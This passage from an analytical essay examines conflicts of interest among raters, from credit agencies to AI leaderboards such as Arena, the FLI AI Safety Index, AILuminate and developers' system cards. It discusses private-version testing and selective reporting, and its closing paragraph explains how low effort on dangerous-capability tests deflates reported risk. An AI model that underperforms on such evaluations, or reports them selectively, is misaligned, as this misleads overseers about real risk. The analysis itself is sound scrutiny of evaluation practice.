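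*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li, describes a later experiment that used a similar method to study raters paid by investors. Graduate business students received the output of a rating model and graded two companies, one safer and one riskier. Some learned that an important client of their agency held a long position in the companies, so it would gain if their securities rose in price. Others learned that the client held a short position and would gain if the securities fell. The students gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ratings when it was short. This bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated. Both results held for the safer and the riskier company.

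Insurers' interest in high grades can only push investor-paid ratings up, but an agency that serves short sellers could have a reason to grade too harshly. It would first have to know its clients' positions, which does happen. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for, among other things, falsely declaring that it did not know whether its subscribers held long or short positions. The SEC found at least three instances in which Sean Egan, the agency's founder and main analyst, had received such information. Keeping clients' positions from the analysts would be a simple safeguard.

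These experiments do not show whether raters know that they are skewing their grades. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, proposed that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them, a theory they call moral seduction. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested a related idea by comparing people's public statements with their private judgements. Someone who is only trying to please a client should be more objective in private, especially when rewarded for accuracy. But people with ties to an interested party remained biased even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public statements, which suggests that they believed what they said.

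If raters are biased without knowing it, a bonus for accuracy will not fully correct them, because they already think they are accurate. It would be better to prevent ties between raters and clients from forming, for instance by assigning raters at random and rotating them often. The Gujarat auditors would have found it hard not to notice their own false reporting, since the same firms reported honestly at one plant and falsely at another in the same season. They were also reporting instrument readings, which leave much less room for self-deception than the value of a company or the prospects of a borrower. Accuracy bonuses may therefore work best for measurements, while independence from the client may matter more for judgements.

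### Conditions for using these remedies elsewhere

Random assignment makes the Gujarat trial strong evidence of cause and effect, but it covers one kind of audit in two regions over two years. Duflo and colleagues doubt that its results apply fully to the state's larger plants, where the auditors are mostly non-profit institutions that care more about their reputations. The laboratory studies isolate causes more precisely, but the participants in the two on credit ratings were business students, and the second study took its method from the first.

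These remedies depend on rating something that two competent people would measure in nearly the same way. Energy use and crash damage qualify, but restaurant stars and ESG ratings don't. Until a bond defaults or is repaid, a back-check of its rating would only be a second opinion. A bonus for matching that opinion would reward an analyst for guessing what the other analyst thinks, and both could be wrong in the same direction.

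There must also be enough qualified raters. Forty-two auditing firms worked in the trial's first year, more volunteered for the new system than it needed, and the engineering colleges that did the back-checks never competed with the firms for work at these plants. Three agencies do nearly all corporate bond ratings. A regulator could stop issuers from choosing among them, but it could hardly drop one for inaccuracy. A shortage of evaluators with the necessary skills and access would also limit proposals to assign auditors to AI developers. Where a rater needs a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year, although longer assignments give raters and clients more time to form ties.

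Finally, someone must have the power to assign raters and make the rated parties pay. Gujarat had a court order and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. 3ie points out that industry, auditors and officials there also broadly agreed that the old system wasn't working. In every other market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Nobody has comparable power over restaurant guides or most product labels, so a similar scheme there would have to be voluntary. Even under a court order, about three in ten of the Gujarat plants sent in no report in a typical year, and more of the parties with something to hide would probably stay out of a voluntary scheme.

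## Audits of AI leaderboards and benchmarks tied to developers

No regulator assigns raters to AI developers or pays to have their scores rechecked, so outsiders who doubt a leaderboard have to rely mostly on what it publishes. The most detailed attempt to check one concerns Arena, a website where users vote on answers from AI models. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena.

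### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the user cast it while the models were anonymous.

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from pairwise contests. It gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ such that

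P(i beats j) = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

and picks the strengths that best fit all the votes. If model A beats B 60% of the time, A is 1.5 times as strong as B. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A is 2.25 times as strong as C and should win 69% of their contests, even if the two never meet. Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the one used in chess, where a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. A 60% win rate therefore corresponds to a lead of 70 points, and a lead of 10 points to a win rate of only 51.4%.

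Arena gives each score a confidence interval and reports the best and worst rank that the intervals allow. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 Arena found two biases in one type of contest. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena adjusted the scores for both.

### From a university project to a $3.1 billion company

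Arena first relied on grants and donations, some from Kaggle, a Google subsidiary. Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025 and announced $100 million of investment the next month. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed results from users' votes. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to Reuters, and at $3.1 billion in October, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

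Like Moody's, Arena now earns part of its income from companies it ranks, but they pay for analysis rather than for the public ranking. When it launched this paid service, it promised to evaluate all released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Sacra, an investment research firm, says customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, so Arena earns more when developers test more versions of their models.

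Some of Arena's owners also own shares in developers whose models it ranks. Lightspeed Venture Partners has invested in Arena and Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Arena, OpenAI and xAI. Moody's and the ESG rater KLD gave higher ratings to companies that shared a large owner with them. No published study appears to have tested for the same pattern in Arena's rankings.

### Private tests before a model's release

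In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Arena before it sold an evaluation service. They accuse it of giving a few large developers more private tests and more data than everyone else, but not of selling ranks.

Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks, so the audit comes from a rival of the companies it criticises. They disclose this, and say they began after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. They combined about two million battles with records of changes to the leaderboard, covering 243 public models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena leaves battles with unreleased models out of its published data, so they also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They attributed anonymous models to companies by asking the models who made them and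 accepting consistent answers, so some attributions may be wrong.

Meta had 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard, Google had ten and the start-up Reka had one. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories. Meta was about to launch its Llama 4 models, so its count is probably higher than in a typical quarter. Although every vote may be honest, this is rating shopping, because Arena sent the results of private tests only to the developer, which could publish just the version with the best score.

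Arena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena had capacity for. It said large companies tested more models because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four for Cohere, all submitted for their own experiments, but Arena's figure includes image models and may cover a longer period.

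Both sides therefore agree that some developers used private testing far more than others, but they disagree about whether all developers had the same opportunity. A published policy doesn't settle this if some developers never realised what it allowed. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, knew about the private previews but was surprised by their scale. Arena's correspondence with developers would show who asked for tests, who received an invitation and whether Arena turned anyone away.

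### How much private testing raises a score

The estimates differ widely, even within *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena's own simulation used identical models with 3,000 votes each. The last column of this table shows how much scores must vary between versions to produce each gain, based on the best-of-N calculation for rating shopping.

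| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points | Standard deviation it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | About 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | About 50 | 27 |
| Arena | 50 | About 11 | 5 |

Arena's figure is about what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a score is roughly 6 points, so a standard deviation of 27 or 65 points would have to come mostly from real differences between the versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, argues that the simulation confuses luck with real differences and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

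The error due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive, though perhaps more slowly than Arena suggests. If the old votes stay in the average, an 11-point error from the first 3,000 votes would fall to 6.6 points after 2,000 more. A real difference between versions doesn't shrink with more votes. A developer that tests 27 versions can release the one that Arena's users like best, while a competitor that tests one has to guess which version they would prefer.

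Singh and colleagues also tested repeated submission on the real site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap. With a margin of error of about 20 points on each score, identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four, and a developer that submitted two copies would gain about 6 points on average by keeping the higher score. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 35, so users probably preferred one version to the other.

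In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 entry ranked second on Arena, but it was an experimental version tuned to please voters. The version the public could download ranked 32nd once Arena added it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model. The voters had judged the experimental version accurately, but anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its rank got a different model.

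### Unequal shares of data

Battles also give developers questions from real users, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

Arena objected that the true share for open models was 40.9%, and that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama. Much of this dispute is about definitions, since the paper's two categories of open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

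The shares are unequal partly because the site shows some models more often. On its busiest day, a model from OpenAI or Google took part in as many as 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka. These are peaks and a poor guide to a typical day. Arena says it shows the best models more often, regardless of developer, because this improves the site for users. It also reweights the votes when it calculates scores, so extra battles should make a model's score more precise without raising it. Any lasting advantage would have to come from what the developer learns from the data.

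To estimate that advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% Arena conversations. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with an AI model as the judge. The copies beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons. The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the paper's reported 112% gain. On MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not help there.

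Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters and doesn't represent its live leaderboard. Rankings on the two have a correlation of 98.6% across models in general, but the correlation could be weaker for a model trained on Arena-style questions. The experiment is good evidence that Arena's data help a model answer such questions. It doesn't measure how many points any developer gained on the leaderboard or identify which developers trained on the data. Memorising old questions would explain little of any gain, since only 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month.

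### Models that stopped appearing

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. They describe all 205 as silently removed, but 205 and 47 add up to more than 243, so at least nine of the 205 must have been listed as retired. Arena had removed 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. These percentages differ much less than how often each type of model appeared in battles.

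Removing a model can distort the ranking because its old votes still count while users' questions change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that is good at Russian gains nothing from this change if it has already been removed. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the final ranking, but Singh and colleagues did not identify a real model whose rank was wrong for this reason.

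### What Arena changed and what it kept

Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired from battles. Since 18 September 2025, if a model collected votes anonymously before its release, Arena has also marked its score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This rule is broader than Arena's original proposal, which applied a similar label only when a developer tested more than ten models at once. But the proposal required 2,000 new votes, while the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, doesn't specify a number. Developers that want an early public score must also confirm in writing that they will release the same model Arena tested, which should prevent another case like Llama 4.

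Singh and colleagues mainly recommended publishing every private score and limiting how many versions a developer can test, for example to three at a time. Arena adopted neither recommendation. A developer may still test several unreleased versions and withdraw any of them, and Arena sends the results only to the developer. Arena's policy reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so unreleased models could appear in up to 80% of battles. Readers still don't know how many versions a developer tried, so they can't subtract the expected gain from picking the best one.

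Arena's rules on how often models appear have become vaguer. The 30 April version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave increased sampling of new and leading models as an example of Arena's adjustments. The later version refers only to adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

The financial stake has also grown since the audit. The AI Evaluations service didn't exist at the time, so its fees can't explain anything Singh and colleagues observed, and their findings can't show whether the fees have affected the ranking since September 2025.

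### How much luck is in a top score

The leading score on a public leaderboard tends to be too high even if nobody tests in private. Every score contains some random error, and the error in the top score is likely to be favourable. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how far the top-ranked model's score on a random sample of tasks exceeded its score on the full set, using 14 AI benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software engineering tasks, they drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and ranked all 173 models on that sample. They repeated this 5,000 times and scaled the average excess down to match a benchmark of 500 tasks.

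Two models shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that luck had added 0.9 percentage points to that score, or between four and five tasks. That is more than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025. When Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks, the two leaders came first only 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place model came first 26.4% of the time. They could not clearly separate the top 13 models.

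Across the 14 benchmarks, the top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than 1 point on seven of them. To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. Their correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

This error comes from having too few tasks, so keeping them secret doesn't fix it. The overstatement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so SWE-bench Verified would need 2,000 tasks to halve it and about 40,000 to reduce it to 0.1 points. Publishing the uncertainty and treating the top 13 models as roughly tied would be easier.

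The correction also applies only to the results on the leaderboard. If a developer ran 20 versions and submitted only the best, the other 19 are missing from the data, so the method can't account for them.

### Developers that fund a benchmark or own part of a rater

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. It commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the questions and most of the solutions. Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its funder. It later said that its contract had prevented disclosure until OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know OpenAI was involved.

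OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on them. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with more computing power and on a different selection of problems, so the gap doesn't prove it misused its access. Epoch AI deserves some credit for publishing a result unfavorable to OpenAI, its funder.

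The late disclosure did harm even if the score was accurate. For a month, readers thought FrontierMath was a test that no developer had seen, and the mathematicians couldn't consider OpenAI's role when deciding whether to contribute. It would have been better for Epoch AI to name OpenAI as the funder at launch and withhold enough solutions from it to allow a separate score on those problems. Epoch AI later withheld the solutions to about 50 problems.

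Scale AI already sold training data to developers on its leaderboards, and its ownership also became an issue in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Three months later Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown, a ranking based on users' votes that competes with Arena's. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the voters come from more than 100 countries and are unpaid.

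No published evidence shows that Scale AI has favoured Meta, but the purchase allows a test like the one on KLD's sister firms. If Meta's models did better on Scale AI's older leaderboards after June 2025, relative to their results elsewhere, shared ownership would be a possible cause. The test would have to follow models listed both before and after the purchase, because Meta was also changing its models.

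### When a developer's own benchmark puts a rival first

Developers sometimes publish results that seem to go against their interests. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, while OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, did so in 38.8%.

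This result is good evidence that Claude ranks above OpenAI's model, because any bias by OpenAI towards its own model would have reduced Claude's lead. It is much weaker evidence that 47.6% is the right level, because OpenAI gains when businesses believe that AI can do professional work, whichever company's model does it best. Michelin similarly profited when people drove to restaurants, whichever ones they chose.

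If a developer's benchmark ranks a rival first, how much this should raise trust in the developer depends on how often a biased developer would publish such a result. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be honest or biased, and that an honest one would rank a rival first half the time. If a biased developer would do so only 10% of the time, one such result raises the chance that the developer is honest from 50% to 83%. But a developer with many benchmarks can let a rival win one to make the others more believable. If a biased developer would rank a rival first 40% of the time, the chance rises only to 56%.

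OpenAI's concession that Claude led on GDPval proved temporary. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that its new GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, well above Claude's earlier leading score. GPT-5.2 may simply have been better, but the earlier result gives no assurance about this one, because OpenAI had time between the two to develop a model with the benchmark in mind. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, so others can repeat part of the test.

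A benchmark's ranking can also depend on technical choices that the developer controls. PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether models can reproduce AI research papers. With one program for running the models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. With another, which pushed models to keep working for longer, o1 scored 24.4% and Claude scored 16.1%. OpenAI reported both results. If it had reported only one, readers would not have seen that the ranking depended on the program.

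### A leaderboard paid for by the French state

A publicly funded comparison site does not need to sell services to developers. In 2024, the French Ministry of Culture launched compar:IA, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models, mostly in French. The government publishes conversations and votes from the site for others to study.

Its first ranking, in November 2025, put a model from the French company Mistral at the top. The French state has an interest in that result, since it promotes the country's AI industry and owns part of Mistral through the public investment bank Bpifrance. But Mistral's model may simply be particularly good at the kind of French that French users like. Arena also collects votes on French conversations, so researchers could compare the same models on both sites. If Mistral's models did equally well in French on Arena, national favouritism would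 be an unlikely explanation, though the two sites attract different users.

### Public data and the records inside a company

Arena states that anyone can audit its leaderboard, because it publishes its ranking code and some of its votes. Outsiders can use these to check the calculation for the published votes, but not how Arena chose which votes to publish or filter out. The published data that Singh and colleagues examined contained no battles with unreleased models.

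| Question | What outsiders can find | What they would need from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Are the published scores calculated correctly? | A recalculation from released votes | Votes that it withheld or filtered out |
| Did a developer publish only its best version? | An approximate count of anonymous models | The private scores |
| Did every developer have the same access? | How many tests each one used | Requests, invitations and refusals |
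| Did a developer train on the questions? | Unusually high scores on old questions | Training data and access records |
| Do paying customers get higher ranks? | Differences from other leaderboards | Customers' names, payments and dates |

The last question matters most for a company that earns $100 million a year, partly from the developers it ranks. With a list of Arena's customers and the dates of their first payments, researchers could make the same comparison that Jiang and colleagues made for S&P. They could check whether a developer's models rose on Arena after it became a customer, relative to the same models' scores on a leaderboard it did not pay. They would have to follow models that were on both leaderboards before the first payment, since a developer may start buying evaluations just as it releases a better model.

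## AI safety indices and developers' scorecards of their own models

Safety ratings grade things such as how much care a developer takes, or how its model behaves when someone tries to misuse it. These are harder to observe than how well a model answers, which leaderboards such as Arena's measure. Much of the evidence comes from the developers, and the raters include campaigners, an industry consortium and the developers' rivals.

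### How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff chose nine companies, partly using Arena's April rankings, and collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy. They used system cards, research papers, news reports and other groups' benchmark results, and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

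Seven outside reviewers received this evidence, sorted into six domains. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score | Overall |
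|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 | F |
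| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 | F |

The institute seems to round scores down when it converts them to letters. Anthropic's six letters average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66, and every other company's score is also higher than the average of its letters. A B− starts at 2.7, so Anthropic just misses it. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would get a B− and only Mistral would fail, rather than the three companies reported in the headline. The institute also lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The scores are therefore a better guide than the letters.

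The six domains count equally, although information sharing has ten indicators and governance has four. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within a domain, each governance indicator would make up 4.2% of the overall score and each information-sharing indicator 1.7%. But reviewers set their own weights, so nobody outside the panel can work out how much any single indicator counted.

### A rater that campaigns on the same subject

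The institute doesn't build AI models, so it has no product competing with those of the companies it grades. But it campaigns for regulation, and low grades for any company support its case. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, that he would like to see "an FDA for AI", meaning a regulator that developers would have to convince of a model's safety before selling it.

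The lowest grades are in the existential safety domain, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, wants proof that a developer can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. Every company would fail by that standard, even one that halved its risk from one in five to one in ten. The standard may well be right, but the grade is best read as a measure of how far companies are from meeting it, and the other domains are more useful for comparing them.

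Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. This is unsurprising, since people who study a technology's dangers tend to be the ones who worry about it. A panel could still include some experts who think the risks are smaller. If they gave similar grades, the charge that the panel is harsh would be much weaker.

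Two of the 37 indicators concern the institute's own activities. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. A company that disagrees with the ban for considered reasons can therefore lose credit on an index of safety practices.

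The direct effect on grades looks small. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, yet it got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did neither. But the effect could still change the overall grade of a company close to a boundary. With equal weights, moving one of the ten information-sharing indicators from an F to an A would add 0.07 to the overall score, and xAI missed a D− by 0.05.

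Answering the survey may matter more because it supplies evidence for other indicators. The five companies that answered took the top five places. If answering were unrelated to rank, the probability of this would be 1 in 126. Meta declined to answer for the previous edition, in December 2025, and ranked sixth, then answered in 2026 and rose to fourth. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and fell from fourth to seventh.

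Other things changed for both companies. Meta published a more detailed safety framework, and the reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of children. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to fill in a safety questionnaire. Still, a rater that depends on voluntary answers has a reason to reward the companies that give them, and Tegmark has described the rising response rate as a sign of the index's success. The institute could test for such favouritism by asking some reviewers to grade from public evidence alone.

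### Money, directors and reviewers

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, the organisation refuses donations from large technology companies and any AI company. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who has no role in its decisions. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts Buterin's 2021 gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency.

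The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that one donor provided 99% of its revenue that year. The donor must be the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit that gave the institute $45.2 million and has its executive director on the board. The money probably comes from Buterin's gift, part of which serves as an endowment. The SEC has a 10% limit on a rating agency's income from one client because the client wants a particular grade. Neither Buterin nor the foundation is being rated, so the institute's dependence on them is less concerning.

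Elon Musk funded the institute's first grant programme soon after its founding in 2014. His AI company, xAI, received a failing grade in 2026, so his funding does not seem to have made the institute much more lenient towards it.

Jaan Tallinn co-founded the institute, has donated to it and is one of its five directors. MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) records his early investment in the company that now ranks first. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said such investments were meant to "displace money that doesn't care", and that he was disappointed Anthropic had not signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. It is unclear whether he still owns shares in Anthropic.

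The tie resembles Berkshire Hathaway's ownership of shares in both Moody's and companies that Moody's rated. But outside reviewers, not the institute's staff, assign the grades, and Tallinn is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. Some of Anthropic's lead also comes from facts that anyone can check. It is the only one of the nine companies to publish both the standing instructions it gives its models and a full description of how they should behave. The institute could remove much of the doubt by stating next to the grades whether any director holds shares in a rated company.

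The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", but some of them lead organisations it funds. Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $1.85 million to a non-profit whose president is Russell. Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), published in the same month as the index, lists another of $1.95 million. Sneha Revanur, another reviewer, founded and leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Encode was due to receive $250,000 from the institute, according to Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025).

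These grants give neither reviewer a reason to favour a particular developer, and both held strong views on AI risk before receiving them. But the grants tie them to the rater, and a reviewer who came to think the grades were too harsh might hesitate to tell a funder so. To count as free of conflicts, a reviewer should have no financial ties to the rater as well as no money from the companies under review.

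### Disagreement between reviewers and between editions

The institute keeps individual grades confidential. This protects reviewers from pressure, but readers cannot tell whether a C means every reviewer gave a C or half gave a B and half gave a D. No published study appears to have measured how closely the reviewers agree.

As a rough calculation, suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and their grades for the same company have a standard deviation of 0.7, about two steps on the letter scale. The standard error is then 0.35 for a domain score and about 0.14 for the overall score, if the errors are independent across domains. The gap of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be only 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, and the gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would be far too small to distinguish the two companies. A reviewer who is harsh on everyone would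 affect the ranking less, because all the scores would shift together.

The institute could publish the spread of reviewers' grades in each domain without naming anyone. It could also give two separate panels the same evidence and compare their grades. If the panels held different views on AI risk, the comparison would show how much the level of the grades depends on the choice of reviewers.

Changes in grades over time are also uncertain. Four companies' published grades fell between December 2025 and July 2026, and one rose, but during that period the institute added a new reviewer and two indicators, on military use and serious incidents. OpenAI's published grade fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is a C+ in the institute's own text, which would mean no change. A simple remedy would be for the panel to regrade a few companies using the previous edition's evidence.

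Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, because the businesses that use such models can add their own safety controls. The objection has some merit, since one indicator measures whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards by further training, which is very difficult once anyone can download the model. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weight models, and each got a C− for current harms, where Mistral got an F. Mistral had also not published the safety framework it promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and releasing open-weight models didn't prevent it from doing so.

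The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify most of what companies report and has to assume their official statements are true. It also often can't tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. A company could therefore get a poor grade for a safety practice it follows but hasn't documented, or a good grade for a well-written policy that nobody follows. The first case resembles that of Europe's tumble dryers, which were efficient but had faulty paperwork.

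### Safety ratings with developers' money or partnership behind them

No major index of AI companies' safety practices appears to get most of its money from the developers it grades. The nearest thing to an industry-funded safety rating is AILuminate, a benchmark that the consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024. MLCommons collects dues from members that include Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia. People from member companies designed the tests with academics and others.

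AILuminate sends a model thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and uses other AI models to judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. MLCommons publishes half of the 24,000 prompts for practice and keeps the rest hidden for official tests. The grade depends on a comparison with a reference system built from open models. A model rated Very Good gives fewer than half as many rule-breaking answers as the reference, and one rated Good gives roughly as many. A model rated Excellent breaks the rules in fewer than one answer in a thousand.

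No model was rated Excellent in the first results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's small Gemma 2 and a Microsoft model were rated Very Good, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 and Google's more powerful Gemini 1.5 Pro were rated Good. Only OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, was rated Poor. The Allen Institute had released OLMo mainly for research, with less work on safeguards, which could explain the grade without any bias by a consortium of companies against an outsider. Google and Meta would also presumably have preferred Very Good for their best models.

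Members' influence on the standard deserves more attention than favouritism in the scores. The first version tested answers to single prompts, so it could not detect a chatbot that gradually encourages a vulnerable user over weeks of conversation. As with the Smart Choices food label, the weakness was in the standard. The choice may have been innocent, since single prompts are much cheaper to test.

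Common Sense Media, an American non-profit known for its reviews of films and games for families, rates AI products by their risk to children. It has also partnered with OpenAI since January 2024, when the two agreed to work on AI guidance for parents and teachers. In January 2026 they merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI.

In its ratings up to September 2025, Common Sense Media rated Anthropic's Claude, which is for adults, a minimal risk, ChatGPT a moderate risk, the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers a high risk, and Meta's assistant unacceptable. OpenAI did better than two large competitors but worse than a third, so the ratings do not show whether it benefited from the partnership. A fair test would have outside testers grade the same conversations without knowing which company made each product. Common Sense Media also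 has a reputation among parents to protect, and parents, unlike drivers who seek out a lenient smog check, want to hear about the dangers.

### System cards as self-declarations

A system card is a self-declaration, like a manufacturer's energy label. EU law prescribes the test behind a refrigerator's label, but AI developers mostly choose their own tests and conditions, and decide which results to publish.

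Developers also want high scores on some tests and low scores on others in the same document. They want high scores for coding or mathematics because these attract customers. They generally want low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because a high score may require costly safeguards or a delayed release. The easiest way to get a low score is to put little effort into the test. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at each dangerous task. A developer that gives it one attempt per task will report about 10%, while one that gives it ten and counts any success will report about 65%, if the attempts are independent. Both figures are accurate, but the second is closer to what a persistent criminal could achieve.

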